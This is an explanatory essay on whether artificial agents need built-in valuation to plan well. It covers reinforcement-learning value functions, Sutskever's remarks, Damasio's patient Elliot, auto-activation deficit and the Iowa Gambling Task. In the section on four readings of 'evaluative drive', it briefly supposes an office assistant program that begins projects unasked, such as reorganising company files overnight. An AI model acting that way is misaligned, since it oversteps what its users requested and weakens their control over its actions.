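# Does competent practical reasoning require evaluative drives in artificial agents?

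## What the question asks and how it arose

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do, and it ends in a choice or an action rather than a belief about what is true. Philosophers have long argued that it takes more than knowledge, because a person can know every fact about two jobs and still need some preference to pick one. Neurologists added evidence from patients with damage to the front of the brain who score well on intelligence tests but manage their lives badly. Some people who think about artificial intelligence (AI) apply these cases to machines. If people cannot plan well without some built-in way of valuing outcomes, perhaps computers cannot either, and then nobody could build a highly capable "goal-free AI", meaning one with no goals of its own. The answer matters for AI safety because a system with no goals of its own would have nothing to pursue against its users' wishes.

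A recent version of the idea came from Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he recalled reading about a man who had lost his emotions after a stroke or an accident. The man still spoke well, solved little puzzles and looked fine on tests, but he took hours to choose socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever wondered what this shows about the role of built-in emotions in making a person a viable agent. When Patel asked for the machine learning counterpart of emotion, Sutskever said it should be "some kind of a value function thing", though he thought the analogy poor because value functions then played little part in AI training. A few minutes later he put the idea more carefully, saying that emotions may modulate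 the human value function in some way that evolution hardcoded, and that people may need this to be effective in the world.

He did not name the man. The story resembles that of Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. Elliot's troubles followed a brain tumour and the operation to remove it.

### Reward, policy and value function

The term "value function" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system finds out by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Reward is a number that arrives after an action, for example 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in a given situation. A value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward to expect from a situation or an action. The quantity it estimates, for a situation $s$ and a policy $\pi$, is

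$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + R_{t+3} + \dots \mid S_t = s\right]$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward one step from now and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that might happen if the agent follows $\pi$ from here on. (Many versions count distant rewards for less.)

Noughts and crosses gives a small example. A learning program keeps a table with one number for every position, its current estimate of the chance of winning from there. Won positions get 1, lost positions get 0 and all the rest start at 0.5. After a move, the program shifts the number for the earlier position $s$ a little toward the number for the later position $s'$:

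$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[V(s') - V(s)\right]$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the value of a position rated 0.5 that leads straight to a win rises to 0.55. Over many games, these updates spread from the final positions back to the openings, and the program can then play well by looking one move ahead and choosing the position with the highest value.

Sutskever was talking about a larger kind of learner, the language model agent. A language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text how to continue a passage. In an agent, the model works in a loop. It writes a next step, other software carries the step out (by running code, say, or searching the web), and the model uses the result to write the step after that. In the plain form of reinforcement learning that Sutskever described, the model takes thousands of steps or more on a problem, something grades the finished solution,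 and that grade becomes the training signal for every step. The model learns nothing until the grade arrives. A value function would let it learn sooner. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Similarly, a model that finds after a thousand steps that its approach is hopeless could get a training signal then, long before it has a solution to grade.

Retellings of the sock story should include a concession Sutskever made later in the interview. He told Patel that value functions would make reinforcement learning more efficient, but that whatever one can do with a value function one can also do without it, "just more slowly". He was talking about how fast a system learns during training, whereas the man in the sock story had trouble making a choice. A trained policy can choose actions without using a value estimate, and some search methods find good policies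 without ever computing one.

The concession also fits the patient only in part. Taking hours to choose socks is certainly slow, but his financial decisions were bad, and slowness would explain that only if he ran out of time and guessed. If a value function provides only speed, then either he lost something more than a value function or slowness does more damage in life than it sounds.

### The argument in six steps

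The argument from the patients to a conclusion about AI has the following steps, each of which requires its own kind of evidence.

1. The patients' reasoning is intact. Psychologists can test this directly, though a normal IQ covers only the kinds of reasoning that IQ tests contain. A patient might have lost some skill that only open-ended problems call on.
2. What the patients lost is valuation. The evidence would come from watching them choose: whether someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, for instance, or whether their bodies react before a risky choice as other people's do.
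3. That loss causes their bad decisions. Two deficits in one patient prove little about cause. Researchers would want to see that patients who lost more valuation decide worse, and that patients with equally large damage elsewhere, whose valuation survives, decide well.
4. An artificial planner faces the same problem. No patient can settle this. It belongs to the theory of planning, which deals with how a system can choose among more courses of action than it has time to examine.
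5. So a capable planner needs built-in valuation. One competent planner without it would refute the claim. Short of that, researchers can look for value signals inside working AI systems, suppress them, and see whether the planning gets worse.
6. So a capable planner cannot be goal-free. Part of this turns on what counts as a goal. The rest is a matter of behaviour, such as whether a system pursues anything from one task to the next or starts things that nobody requested.

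Sutskever never went as far as the last of these, and he hedged on whether valuation has to be built in. Patel asked whether it might come implicitly from pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a vast body of mostly human text. Sutskever thought it could, but said this was not obvious. The suggestion is not far-fetched, since people write so much about what they like, regret or fear. If it is right, a model could learn valuation as it learns grammar, without engineers having to build it in.

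### Four readings of "evaluative drive"

The larger difficulty is the word "valuation". Here, an "evaluative drive" is whatever makes a system treat some outcomes as better than others and act accordingly. At least four very different things fit that description.

- A supplied criterion is a standard of success that comes from outside, with the task. A driver tells a route planner to minimise time, and the planner ranks routes by minutes. If the driver switches to shortest distance, it ranks them by kilometres, and nothing of the old ranking remains.
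- An internal evaluation is an estimate, computed inside the system, of how good a situation or option is. A chess program gives each position a score, perhaps +3 for being a knight ahead, and searches for moves that lead to higher scores.
- A standing goal is a preference that persists across tasks and can start action without a request. An office assistant program would have one if it began projects unasked, say by reorganising the company's files on a quiet night, and kept coming back to the files whatever its users gave it to do.
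- A felt emotion is a conscious state with a pleasant or unpleasant quality. A person who dreads a phone call, and therefore puts it off until Friday, is in such a state.

These distinctions are not sharp. A route planner that adds up minutes is computing a kind of estimate, and hardly any useful planner could have a criterion without any evaluation. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a supplied criterion, and the value function is an internal evaluation of how things are going by that criterion. Still, a system can have one of these without the rest. The chess program may score millions of positions, but it does not start games by itself and does nothing after a game ends.

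In people, felt emotion and internal evaluation may be much harder to separate. Valence is the pleasant or unpleasant side of emotions, moods and desires. In *On Valence*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers describes a growing view that it serves as the common currency of all intuitive decisions, in humans and other animals. He compares the view that valence is a kind of command ("more of this!" or "less of this!") with the one he prefers, that it represents how good or bad something is for the creature. If he is right, a human feeling includes an evaluation, and an injury that removed the feeling would also remove the evaluation. The patients would then be poor evidence about whether a machine could have the evaluation without the feeling.

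The six-step argument runs into a problem whichever meaning of "valuation" is used throughout. If the word means a supplied criterion, it is nearly a truism that a planner needs valuation, because nothing can select the best plan without some standard of best. But the conclusion about goals does not follow, since the route planner meets this condition and nobody would credit it with goals of its own. If the word means internal evaluation, the claim about planners becomes a serious engineering claim, possibly true, but the chess program is still a counterexample to the step from valuation to goals. If it means a standing goal, that final step is true by definition, but the patients would have to lack lasting preferences, and a man who struggles to choose socks and invests badly does not obviously fit that description. Felt emotion fits the patient's story best, but the claim about planners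 then implies that anything able to plan must be conscious, and a brain injury is weak evidence for so broad a claim.

The argument that competent practical reasoning requires evaluative drives sounds strong when the meaning of "evaluative drive" shifts along the way. It starts with a man who felt nothing, moves to a planner that needs some score for its options, and ends with an AI that has purposes of its own. Each stage is plausible under the meaning it uses, but the argument gives no reason to move from one meaning to the next.

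### Earlier versions and an early objection

Computer scientists drew on Damasio's patients long before Sutskever did. In *Affective Computing*, the book that proposed giving computers emotional abilities, Picard (1997) compared the AI programs of the time to Elliot. The programs held a great deal of expert knowledge, usually as large sets of rules, but made bad decisions. When Elliot tried to set a date for an appointment, he would endlessly find considerations for one time and then another. Picard concluded that computers will need "emotions or emotion-like mechanisms" to be really good at making decisions. Including emotion-like mechanisms makes the claim much easier to accept, because such a mechanism could be just an internal evaluation, such as a number that cuts a search short. More recently, *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) likened patients with frontal damage to a language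 model whose internal emotion signals are present during an experience but absent when it recalls that experience.

Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, objected to the claim that intelligence needs emotion. He wrote that some people who argue for it are only defending the truism that action needs motives and choosing needs preferences. The claim is empty if "emotion" covers every goal and preference, and false if it means the disruptive states in which one part of the mind interferes with another, since those states often get in the way of sensible decisions. In 1981, Sloman and Monica Croucher had argued that an intelligent robot with limited resources, in a fast-changing world, would need mechanisms that make emotional states possible. Readers misunderstood them to mean that the robot would need the emotions themselves, which could be unnecessary by-products of those mechanisms.

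Edge's *Caring Machines*, a short essay built around the same patient, changes what it means by "wanting" within two sentences. It starts from the premise that deciding requires wanting one outcome more than another, which is hard to deny if wanting is just ranking. It then describes wanting as a visceral pang that arises from circuits deep in the brain. The essay concludes that machines that think but do not feel will never decide anything, so they will never rebel, and people have nothing to fear from them. This is nearly the reverse of the six-step argument's conclusion. The same premise about valuation therefore supports opposite forecasts, depending on whether one starts from the capability of machines or from their lack of feeling. Language model agents already select one action over another, so anyone who accepts the essay's view has to hold either that these agents feel something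 or that what they do is not deciding.

### What a damaged brain can show

All of these texts rely on evidence from patients with brain lesions. A lesion is an area of tissue damaged by a stroke, a tumour, an injury or surgery. In the best-known cases it lies in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. A brain scan can show that a region is active while someone makes a decision, but the person might have made the decision without it. Lesions provide stronger evidence of a region's role, because if damage to the region is followed by a deficit, the region probably contributed to the lost ability.

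The inference has limits. The main one, which Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues (2023) describe in *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, is that when a lesion of structure X impairs process Y, damage to X is sufficient for the impairment but need not be necessary. For example, damage outside the hippocampus, the structure most people associate with memory, can also cause amnesia. Researchers also can't assign injuries at random, and a patient may have had other problems before the damage, which is why *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* classes the method as only quasi-experimental. Finally, natural lesions don't follow anatomical borders. *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* points out that if two neighbouring regions are always damaged together, studying more patients won't separate their functions.

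When a patient with brain damage scores well on tests but makes bad decisions, neuropsychologists call the pattern a dissociation, meaning that the damage impairs one function and spares another. A single dissociation may only mean that one task is harder than the other, and managing everyday life is harder than most tests. Neuropsychologists therefore trust a double dissociation more. *Methods matter* gives the standard definition, in which damage somewhere else in the brain produces the opposite pattern.

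Sloman found a further gap in Damasio's reasoning, as Sloman understood it. Frontal damage impairs both emotion and intelligent conduct, and Damasio inferred from this that intelligence requires emotion. But two abilities can depend on a shared mechanism without either depending on the other, just as a fridge and a kitchen light can depend on the same fuse.

Even a flawless lesion study compares only damaged and undamaged human brains, so it can show how people make decisions. It cannot show that every decision-maker needs a vmPFC, or something that does the same job, because it includes no systems of another design. A single patient can still show what is possible. Sloman notes that one genuine example proves that a thing can happen, so a man who could explain a sound decision but not make one would prove that a mind can have the first ability without the second. Researchers can look for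 this knowing-doing gap in a language model without first deciding what an emotion is.

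## Patients who reason well but cannot decide or cannot start

Some people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) stay busy, talk intelligently and make ruinous choices. Others, with damage deeper in the brain, sit idle for hours but answer sensibly and carry out requests when someone prompts them. Sutskever and Picard both drew on the vmPFC patients, but the idle patients look more like a machine that acts only on request.

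### Phineas Gage

Phineas Gage is the most famous case but also the weakest evidence. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar through the left cheek of Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont, and out of the top of his head. He was talking again within minutes. His physician, John Harlow, wrote twenty years later that Gage had become profane, obstinate and capricious, and that he gave up plans as soon as he had made them. His employers refused to take him back. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) quotes an early description in which Gage would not take $1,000 for a few pebbles from a river bed, so he may have misjudged what things were worth.

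Nobody gave Gage a psychological test, and nobody could scan his brain, though Hanna Damasio and her colleagues later estimated the path of the bar from photographs and measurements of his skull. Writers have filled the gaps in his later life with guesses. *Unpleasantness in Vermont*, the opening chapter of Antonio Damasio's book on these patients, contains one such guess, that Gage was "drinking and brawling" in San Francisco. The same chapter records that he found farm and labouring work in the area and had earlier driven stagecoaches in Chile. Some researchers now think he recovered something like a normal life.

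Gage is an odd example of a man without emotion, since Harlow credited him with "the animal passions of a strong man". Damasio admits that the record is too sparse to be certain that Gage's emotions were reduced.

### Elliot

In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio (1994) describes a patient he calls Elliot, whose case he and Paul Eslinger had published in 1985 under the initials EVR. Elliot had been a successful accountant, according to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, and a happily married father of two and a leader in his community, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*. Then a meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain, grew to the size of a small orange and pressed both his frontal lobes upward. Surgeons removed it, along with the frontal tissue it had damaged.

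Scans of Elliot's brain showed damage to the lower and inner parts of both frontal lobes. On the right side, the damage extended well beyond the vmPFC. It had destroyed the white matter, the nerve fibers under the cortex, and left a large part of the right frontal cortex unable to function. Damasio calls Elliot an especially pure version of the condition. His symptoms may fit that description, but his lesion fits it less well because the damage was so widespread.

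Elliot's results were normal on test after test. His IQ was in the superior range, and he scored average or better on every part of the standard adult intelligence scale. He made no mistakes when asked to remember three consonants while counting backwards. Damasio expected him to fail the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and has to notice when the examiner changes the rule. Many patients with frontal damage stick to the old rule, but Elliot completed six categories in seventy sorts, which most such patients cannot do.

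At work, though, he might start to sort a client's documents and then spend the whole day reading one of them. Or he might spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort them by date, size or relevance. He lost that job and then others. He collected junk and started businesses. He ignored warnings from his family and friends and put all his savings into a home-building partnership with a man his old company had fired, and he went bankrupt. He divorced, remarried and divorced again.

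The 1985 report, which Messimeris and colleagues quote at length, contains the closest parallel to Sutskever's example of the socks. To choose a restaurant, EVR would consider each one's seating plan, menu, atmosphere and management, and drive to each to see how busy it was. This could take two hours or more, and he still could not decide. He compared brands and prices in similar detail before making small purchases.

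A good explanation has to cover both Elliot's excessive care over dinner and his carelessness with his savings. Damasio came to his explanation only after many hours of interviews, when he noticed that Elliot described his own ruin without any sign of distress. Damasio felt he was suffering more from the story than Elliot was. A colleague, Daniel Tranel, showed Elliot pictures of burning houses and injured people, and Elliot said afterwards that subjects that had once moved him strongly no longer did, either positively or negatively.

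Damasio suspected that this coldness kept Elliot from assigning different values to different options, and so made his decision-making landscape "hopelessly flat". In the terms used here, Elliot would have lost an internal evaluation. That would explain the restaurants well but the bankruptcy less well, because Elliot's friends had told him which option was bad and he did not dither over it. Damasio also suggested that the coldness might have made Elliot's thoughts too unsteady to last until he had made a choice. He described this as a subtle defect in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it. Emotion would still be the underlying cause, but the ability that failed would be one that psychologists normally count as part of reasoning.

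By 1994 Damasio had studied twelve patients with this type of damage and found both bad decisions and flat emotion in all of them. The way patients were selected could explain some of this pattern. Elliot reached Damasio because his life had collapsed and the authorities had refused him disability benefits. A person with the same lesion who kept a job and a marriage would have had much less reason to visit the laboratory. Group studies find smaller effects on choice, and Messimeris and colleagues note that patients with vmPFC damage can still make decisions readily.

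### What Saver and Damasio tested

The six-step argument starts from the claim that the patients' reasoning is intact. A high IQ does not prove this, because Elliot might have forgotten how people behave. Jeffrey Saver and Damasio examined this possibility in a 1991 study, which *Descartes' Error* describes in detail.

Saver gave Elliot five tasks. One measured whether he could think of options in four awkward situations. In one situation, a person has broken a spouse's flower pot, and Elliot had to suggest ways to keep the spouse from getting angry. He came up with as many relevant solutions across the task as the comparison group. Another task measured whether he thought about consequences without a reminder. In one of its stories, a bank teller hands over too much money, and Elliot had to say what the customer would think and what would happen next. He did better on this task than the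 comparison group.

He also had to work out how to reach social goals. Each of ten stories gave him a starting point and a good ending, such as a newcomer having many friends in the neighbourhood, and he filled in the steps impeccably. He was normal at predicting how thirty cartoon scenes would continue. He also judged moral dilemmas, including whether a man should steal a drug to keep his wife from dying, and justified his answers. His reasons put him between the fourth and fifth of five stages on a scale of moral development, which Damasio calls an excellent result.

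At the end of one session, after listing plenty of workable options, Elliot smiled and added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

Damasio concluded that the defect sets in late, at or near the point of choice. He points out that most of the tasks didn't require Elliot to choose anything, so his normal scores show only that he had the knowledge and could access it. But in earlier sessions with Eslinger, Elliot had answered questions that did require a choice, such as whether he would steal if he were almost certain to get away with it, and whether he would buy or sell a company's shares given their recent price. His answers were much like anyone else's. They show a gap between knowing and doing more clearly than his remark about the options does, because he stated reasonable choices in the same areas where he made terrible ones.

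*Changes in Cognition and Decision Making Capacity Following Brain Tumour Resection* describes the 1991 patient as having difficulty choosing an option or carrying one out.

That summary covers two different failures. Someone who cannot rank the options needs a better way to value them. If they rank the options correctly and then do something else, their judgement no longer guides what they do.

The tests may also have missed a problem with reasoning. The test problems Elliot was given were short and verbal. In life, as Damasio notes, other people respond to each move, and the changed situation calls for new options. A man who handles the flower pot problem well might still reason badly after the third or fourth exchange. When standard tests failed to detect anything wrong with Elliot, Damasio wrote that "the problem here lies with the tests, not with the patients". Since tests can miss a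 defect that cost a man his savings, they can also miss one in open-ended reasoning.

### The icy road and the appointment book

Two more of Damasio's stories are about a single patient with vmPFC damage. Picard says one of them is about Elliot, but *Descartes' Error* refers only to "one of our patients".

This man drove to the laboratory on a day of freezing rain. He saw a woman ahead of him skid on a patch of ice, brake in panic and slide into a ditch. He then drove calmly and safely over the same patch, and later explained how to drive correctly on ice. Damasio thought the man's lack of normal emotional signals had helped him, since most people would have had to fight an urge to brake.

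The next day Damasio offered the patient two dates, a few days apart, for his next visit. The patient spent most of half an hour going through reasons for and against each date, including other engagements and the possible weather. Damasio and his colleagues finally told him to come on the second date. The patient said "That's fine", put away his appointment book and left.

The man on the ice could still evaluate some outcomes. He treated staying on the road as better than ending up in the ditch, and acted accordingly. He could also follow the rules for driving on ice at each moment. He had no such rules for choosing between the two dates, which were about equally good, and more reasons were unlikely to separate them. Most people would notice that they were wasting time, and would toss a coin or let the other person pick. Damasio says much the same, and attributes the patient's failure to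 missing somatic markers, the learned bodily signals that he thinks label options as good or bad. On this account, the patient failed to judge the value of further thinking, which is a narrower failure than being unable to tell good outcomes from bad ones.

### How the story changed in retelling

Sutskever's account to Patel differs from this record in three ways. His mistake about the cause of the damage is harmless, but the other two differences make the case look stronger than it is.

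Sutskever said that the man felt no emotion, but Damasio reports that Elliot was quietly humorous and had rare, quick bursts of anger. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a forum post from the same day, asked whether the loss of emotion was complete and whether the injury might also have damaged cognition. The loss was incomplete, and nobody can rule out damage to cognition because so much of Elliot's right frontal lobe no longer worked.

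Sutskever also said that the man became extremely bad at making any decisions. Damasio's chapter on Elliot doesn't mention socks, and Elliot made plenty of decisions, including a second marriage and several business ventures. The story had already begun to change in the 1990s. *The extraordinary work of the neurobiologist Antonio Damasio* (Monbiot, 1996), written after Damasio lectured in Oxford, describes patients who spend hours deciding which of two doors to enter. Such a patient seems unable to choose at all, and would be much better evidence that choice is impossible without emotion than a man who drives from restaurant to restaurant, since that man is overdoing something other people do for a few minutes.

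### People who do nothing until someone asks

In 1981 the Paris neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients with a very different problem, which neurologists call auto-activation deficit, athymhormia or loss of psychic self-activation. Left alone, these patients may stay in bed or on a sofa all day, and when someone asks what they are thinking about, they often answer "Nothing". The cause is usually damage on both sides of the brain, either to the basal ganglia, which are clusters of nerve cells strongly connected to the frontal lobes, or to the thalamus, which is part of the same circuits.

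Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a man who dived into his swimming pool, stopped swimming and sank, aware that he was drowning but not moved to do anything about it. He kicked his way up only when his daughter jumped in to save him. An 18-year-old woman, whose parents had left her in the shade on a beach, felt the heat as the sun moved round but stayed where she was and suffered second-degree burns. A 70-year-old teacher called her nephew's death tragic and said that it would once have devastated her. This is a popular article, and its confident account of Mr. M's thoughts underwater is suspect. Still, the examples suggest that a person can know that an outcome is bad, and even feel discomfort, without starting to act.

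Medical reports are less clear-cut. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes a three-year follow-up of LD, a 26-year-old kitchen worker. A heroin overdose had stopped his circulation for an unknown time, and he spent 15 days in a coma. After he woke, he neither spoke nor began any activity unless someone stimulated him. When his doctors questioned him, he said that his mind was completely empty and that he had no feelings, though he thought he might have some in an exceptionally intense situation. His voice was faint, but he could raise it for a while on request. Several drugs, including levodopa, had no effect on his inertia.

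LD did well on some tests and badly on others:

| Test | Normal score | At 15 months | At 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices (visual puzzles) | 100 ± 15 | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal intelligence | 100 ± 15 | 79 | 84 |
| Digits repeated in order | 6 ± 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Words recalled later without cues | 14 ± 1.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Words produced for a given letter | 16 ± 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Categories found in a modified Wisconsin test | 5 ± 1 | 2 | 3 |
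| Sorting rules named correctly in a California test | 14 ± 2 | 2 | 3 |

He could solve visual puzzles about as well as most people, but he had trouble recalling words and finding or naming rules. Several of his low scores suggest executive deficits, which are weaknesses in skills that organise other thinking, such as planning and switching between rules. He did much worse on card sorting than Elliot, whose poor decisions are better known.

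After three years LD was choosing films to watch, going shopping regularly and dreaming again. His scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75%. But his executive deficits had hardly changed, and he still relied on other people to plan and carry out anything complex. The return of drive was therefore not enough to make him a competent planner. His case offers little evidence about whether drive is necessary, because he planned poorly with and without it.

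Riveros and colleagues attribute the uneven recovery to the position of the damage, which was worse in the upper part of the basal ganglia than in the lower part. They think the upper circuits serve mainly cognition and the lower ones motivation. Two earlier cases fit this idea. A patient with damage to the lower part of the pallidum, one of the basal ganglia, had a behavioural disorder without executive deficits, while a patient with damage to its upper part had executive deficits but could still start things. Together the cases form a double dissociation, but it depends on two people whom different teams examined. LD alone is a poor test of the idea because he also had reduced blood flow in both prefrontal areas and shrinkage of the hippocampi. Riveros and colleagues list his diffuse injury as a limitation.

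*Disrupted auto-activation, dysexecutive and confabulating syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a 78-year-old woman who could still solve puzzles well but had lost other abilities after a stroke in both thalami and the right putamen, part of the basal ganglia. Seven months after the stroke, she scored at the 95th percentile on a version of Raven's matrices but did not complete a single category in 64 trials of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. She did nothing without strong external stimulation, and her answers to questions were often fluent but false. For example, she lived in a nursing home but said that she got up at six to make breakfast for her children, who had left home long before. She could not safely have managed her own affairs, even when asked to.

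*Loss of psychic self-activation with bithalamic infarction* (Bogousslavsky, Regli and colleagues, 1991) reports two cleaner cases, both stroke patients who showed no impairment on formal neuropsychological tests. They had been active people but became indifferent and inert. Repeated stimulation by another person could reverse the inertia. The patients needed constant outside direction and lacked emotional reactions, which reminded the doctors of robots.

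### Choosing badly and starting nothing

Elliot collected junk, started businesses and remarried without being asked. His pursuits did not last, but he clearly had preferences that could start action, so his case is weak evidence about life without standing goals. It is relevant to internal evaluation and felt emotion, but we cannot use it to separate the two because both seem to have declined together.

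Auto-activation deficit bears much more directly on standing goals. Patients can work to a criterion someone else supplies, as when an examiner hands them a puzzle. They also seem to retain some internal evaluation, since the teacher still judged her nephew's death to be tragic. But their preferences have lost all or nearly all ability to make them act unprompted. Their emotions are usually flat as well, so we cannot tell from their cases which loss causes the inertia.

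The two conditions partly overlap. Elliot needed prompting to get going in the morning. *Descartes' Error* also describes a New York stockbroker, first reported in 1932, who lost much of both frontal lobes to a tumour and surgery. He still played checkers well and kept making plans for his return to work, but he never carried out even the simplest of them.

If the two robot-like patients were as unimpaired as their tests suggest, a person can lose nearly all standing goals and still reason well when asked. This counts against any claim that reasoning itself needs standing goals, but it does not show that such a person would make good decisions. The tests were mostly puzzles and memory tasks, which Elliot also passed, and none of these reports describes asking an inert patient to pick a business partner or invest a year's savings. The person who prompts the patient also makes part of the decision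 by choosing what needs doing and when to begin.

A fairer comparison would need a laboratory task that has people choose repeatedly, with something to lose, and that reproduces Elliot's kind of failure. Damasio's group built the Iowa Gambling Task for that purpose.

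## The Iowa Gambling Task and why patients lose at it

The Iowa Gambling Task (IGT) is a card game with gains, losses and no practical way to calculate the odds. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues at the University of Iowa introduced it in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994). The experimenter sets the criterion of success by telling players to make as much money as they can. But players have to work out how good each deck is, and for that they need an internal evaluation learned from their gains and losses.

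### How the game works

The player faces four decks, A, B, C and D, that look the same, and receives a loan of $2,000 in play money. The player turns over one card at a time and may switch decks at any point. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty, which the player discovers only after turning the card over. The game stops after 100 cards, but the player doesn't know that in advance.

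Each card from deck A or B pays $100, and each card from C or D pays $50. The penalties more than cancel the difference. Chiu and Lin (2007), in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, list the original decks card by card, and the first ten cards of each work out as follows:

| | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per card | $100 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
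| Cards with a penalty | 3rd, 5th, 7th, 9th, 10th | 9th | 3rd, 5th, 7th, 9th, 10th | 10th |
| Size of each penalty | $150 to $350 | $1,250 | $50 | $250 |
| Total pay | $1,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| Total penalties | $1,250 | $1,250 | $250 | $250 |
| Net result | −$250 | −$250 | +$250 | +$250 |

On average, a card from A or B loses $25 and a card from C or D gains $25. Someone who picked at random would roughly break even.

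The first few cards make decks A and B look better than C and D. After two cards from each deck, A and B have paid $200 apiece, while C and D have paid $100 apiece. Deck B misleads players the most, because it pays $800 over its first eight cards with no penalty. The ninth card carries a $1,250 penalty, which leaves the player $350 down. If the player keeps drawing from B, four more cards bring the total to $50 above zero, and then the fourteenth card carries another $1,250 penalty. Deck A's penalties start earlier, but its running total doesn't drop below zero until the tenth card.

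A player who likes the bad decks at first is therefore reading the evidence correctly, but must later change their mind to win. The player must also estimate, because keeping an exact tally is too hard. Bechara and colleagues asked some healthy volunteers with superior memory and IQ to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, and none could give the net figures for the decks.

### How Elliot and six similar patients played

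Bechara and colleagues tested Elliot and six other patients with vmPFC damage. They compared these patients with 44 healthy people and with nine patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the upper outer part of the frontal lobes.

The healthy players sampled all four decks, went back to A and B several times, and then moved more and more to C and D. Elliot and the six similar patients began in much the same way but kept returning to A and B. Over the whole game, these patients took more cards from the bad decks than from the good ones, whereas healthy players did the reverse. The nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain played like the healthy group, although several of them had poor memories. Elliot played again a month later, the next day, and after six months without improving, while five healthy people who repeated the game got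 better.

After a big penalty, both the patients and healthy players avoided that deck for a while, but the patients went back to it after a few more cards. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences, good or bad, so immediate prospects controlled what they did. The researchers called this "myopia" for the future.

The experiment has two limits. As with Damasio's earlier patients, the group picked only people with a record of bad decisions, so the result shows that the game can detect the problem in people known to have it, but not how often the damage causes it. Also, the score depends only on which cards a player takes. Someone who spent an hour deciding on each card but always took it from deck C would score very well, so the game measures something closer to Elliot's failed investments and does not test the indecision in the stories about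 restaurants and socks.

### Short sight, or trouble changing a first impression

Patients might choose the bad decks because they find rewards too attractive or because penalties don't bother them. To test this, the Iowa group reversed the game. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, describe the published version, in which the good decks carried high immediate penalties and even higher delayed rewards, and the bad decks carried low penalties and even lower rewards. Someone greedy for rewards or indifferent to penalties should have done well at this version. Patients with vmPFC damage again did worse than healthy players. They also did worse when the group made the long-run results of the bad decks more severe.

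In both the original game and the reversed one, the better decks look worse at the start. A person who could weigh the future well but could not give up a first impression would fail at both, so the reversed game may support the myopia account less than it seems to.

Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, separated the two explanations by changing the order of the cards. In their version, the bad decks produced losses early, so players never formed a preference they had to unlearn. Patients with vmPFC damage then played about as well as healthy people. Fellows and Farah attribute most of these patients' trouble in the original game to poor reversal learning, which is the ability to notice that a choice that used to be rewarded no longer is.

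This is a serious problem for the myopia account. In the reordered game, the bad decks still paid twice as much per card and lost money in the long run, so someone who looked only at the immediate pay should have kept choosing them. The result is also hard to reconcile with Damasio's picture of a "flat" landscape in which no option looks better than another, because to play normally, the patients had to combine gains and losses into some estimate of each deck and act on it. One could reply that a heavy loss near the start is itself an immediate consequence, which could scare even a short-sighted player away for good. But this is less likely given that in the original game, a $1,250 penalty kept the same patients away for only a few cards.

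Elliot is hard to explain on the reversal account, because he coped with the rule changes in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The difference may lie in the feedback. In the Wisconsin test, the examiner says "right" or "wrong" after each card, so the player can notice a rule change at once. In the IGT, a deck keeps paying $100 per card after it turns bad, and the player has to decide how much one large loss should count against many small wins.

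Fellows and Farah also found that damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex impairs play, and that a problem with reversal learning does not explain this impairment. But the nine comparison patients in the 1994 study, some of whom had dorsolateral damage, had no difficulty. Small samples could explain the conflict. If Fellows and Farah are right, people can lose at this game for different reasons, and a low score does not specifically indicate vmPFC damage.

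### Giving recent cards too much weight

Another way to find out what goes wrong is to fit a learning model to a player's choices, one card at a time. Hochman, Yechiam and Bechara (2010), in *Recency gets larger as lesions move from anterior to posterior locations*, did this with data from 14 patients with prefrontal damage. In their model, a player holds an expectation $E$ for each deck and adjusts it after every card from that deck:

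$$E \leftarrow E + \phi\,(v - E)$$

Here $v$ is the value of the latest card and $\phi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much that card counts. The noughts and crosses program uses the same kind of update. When $\phi$ is high, recent cards far outweigh older ones, which psychologists call a recency effect.

Suppose a player expects $100 from deck B and then draws the ninth card, which pays $100 and costs $1,250, for a net loss of $1,150. (For simplicity, a dollar lost counts here as much as a dollar won.) If $\phi$ is 0.2, the expectation falls to −$150, and it takes five ordinary $100 cards to bring it back above zero. If $\phi$ is 0.8, the expectation falls to −$900, but two $100 cards bring it back above zero. The player with the higher $\phi$ reacts more strongly to the loss and recovers from it sooner. Patients who leave a deck after a big penalty and return a few cards later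 behave much like this player.

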